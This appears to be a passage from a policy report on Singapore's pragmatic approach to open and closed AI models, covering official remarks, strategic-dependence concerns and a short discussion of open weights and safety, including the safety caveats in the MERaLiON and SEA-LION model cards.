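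The closest thing to a declaration of neutrality came at a summit held by the news outlet Semafor. Asked about shifting US policy on technology exports, Teo said that organisations have a choice in how they adopt AI and "will have to go with the models that best serve their interests" (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Panel Discussion*).

Singapore's approach to open models is better described as "pragmatic" than "pro-open". Ngiow, Mah and Kang, of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describe Singapore's AI strategy as a whole as pragmatic. A government that favoured openness for its own sake might turn down a better closed product or make open weights a condition of public funding. Singapore's published priorities include neither. It releases its own language models because that attracts data and users, and it buys closed ones when they meet its needs.

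Singapore could still move further towards open models for pragmatic reasons. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore warned in GovInsider's *Is AI the next layer of digital public infrastructure?* that dependence on outside models could become a strategic risk if prices jumped or suppliers restricted access. The US order shows that restricted access was a plausible concern.

### Openness and safety

The alliance's founders argued that open development makes AI safer, because more people can inspect models, find faults and fix them. The main objection is that a developer cannot recall weights after release. If criminals use a model, its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make them switch to it. The same permanence is useful to Singapore, because no foreign government can switch off a model already on Singapore's own servers.

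Developers can keep dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of the training data for models they release. This makes misuse harder but does not rule it out, because anyone with the weights can gather the missing material and train the model on it.

Singapore's ministers have called for testing AI before deployment and for international work on safety, but in the statements above they take no position on whether developers should release weights. Both national programmes leave much of the safety work to users. The model cards for MERaLiON-3-10B and SEA-LION v4.5 warn that the models have not had safety training and tell developers to do their own. IMDA's programme page, last updated in January 2026, still describes SEA-LION as "safety-tuned".
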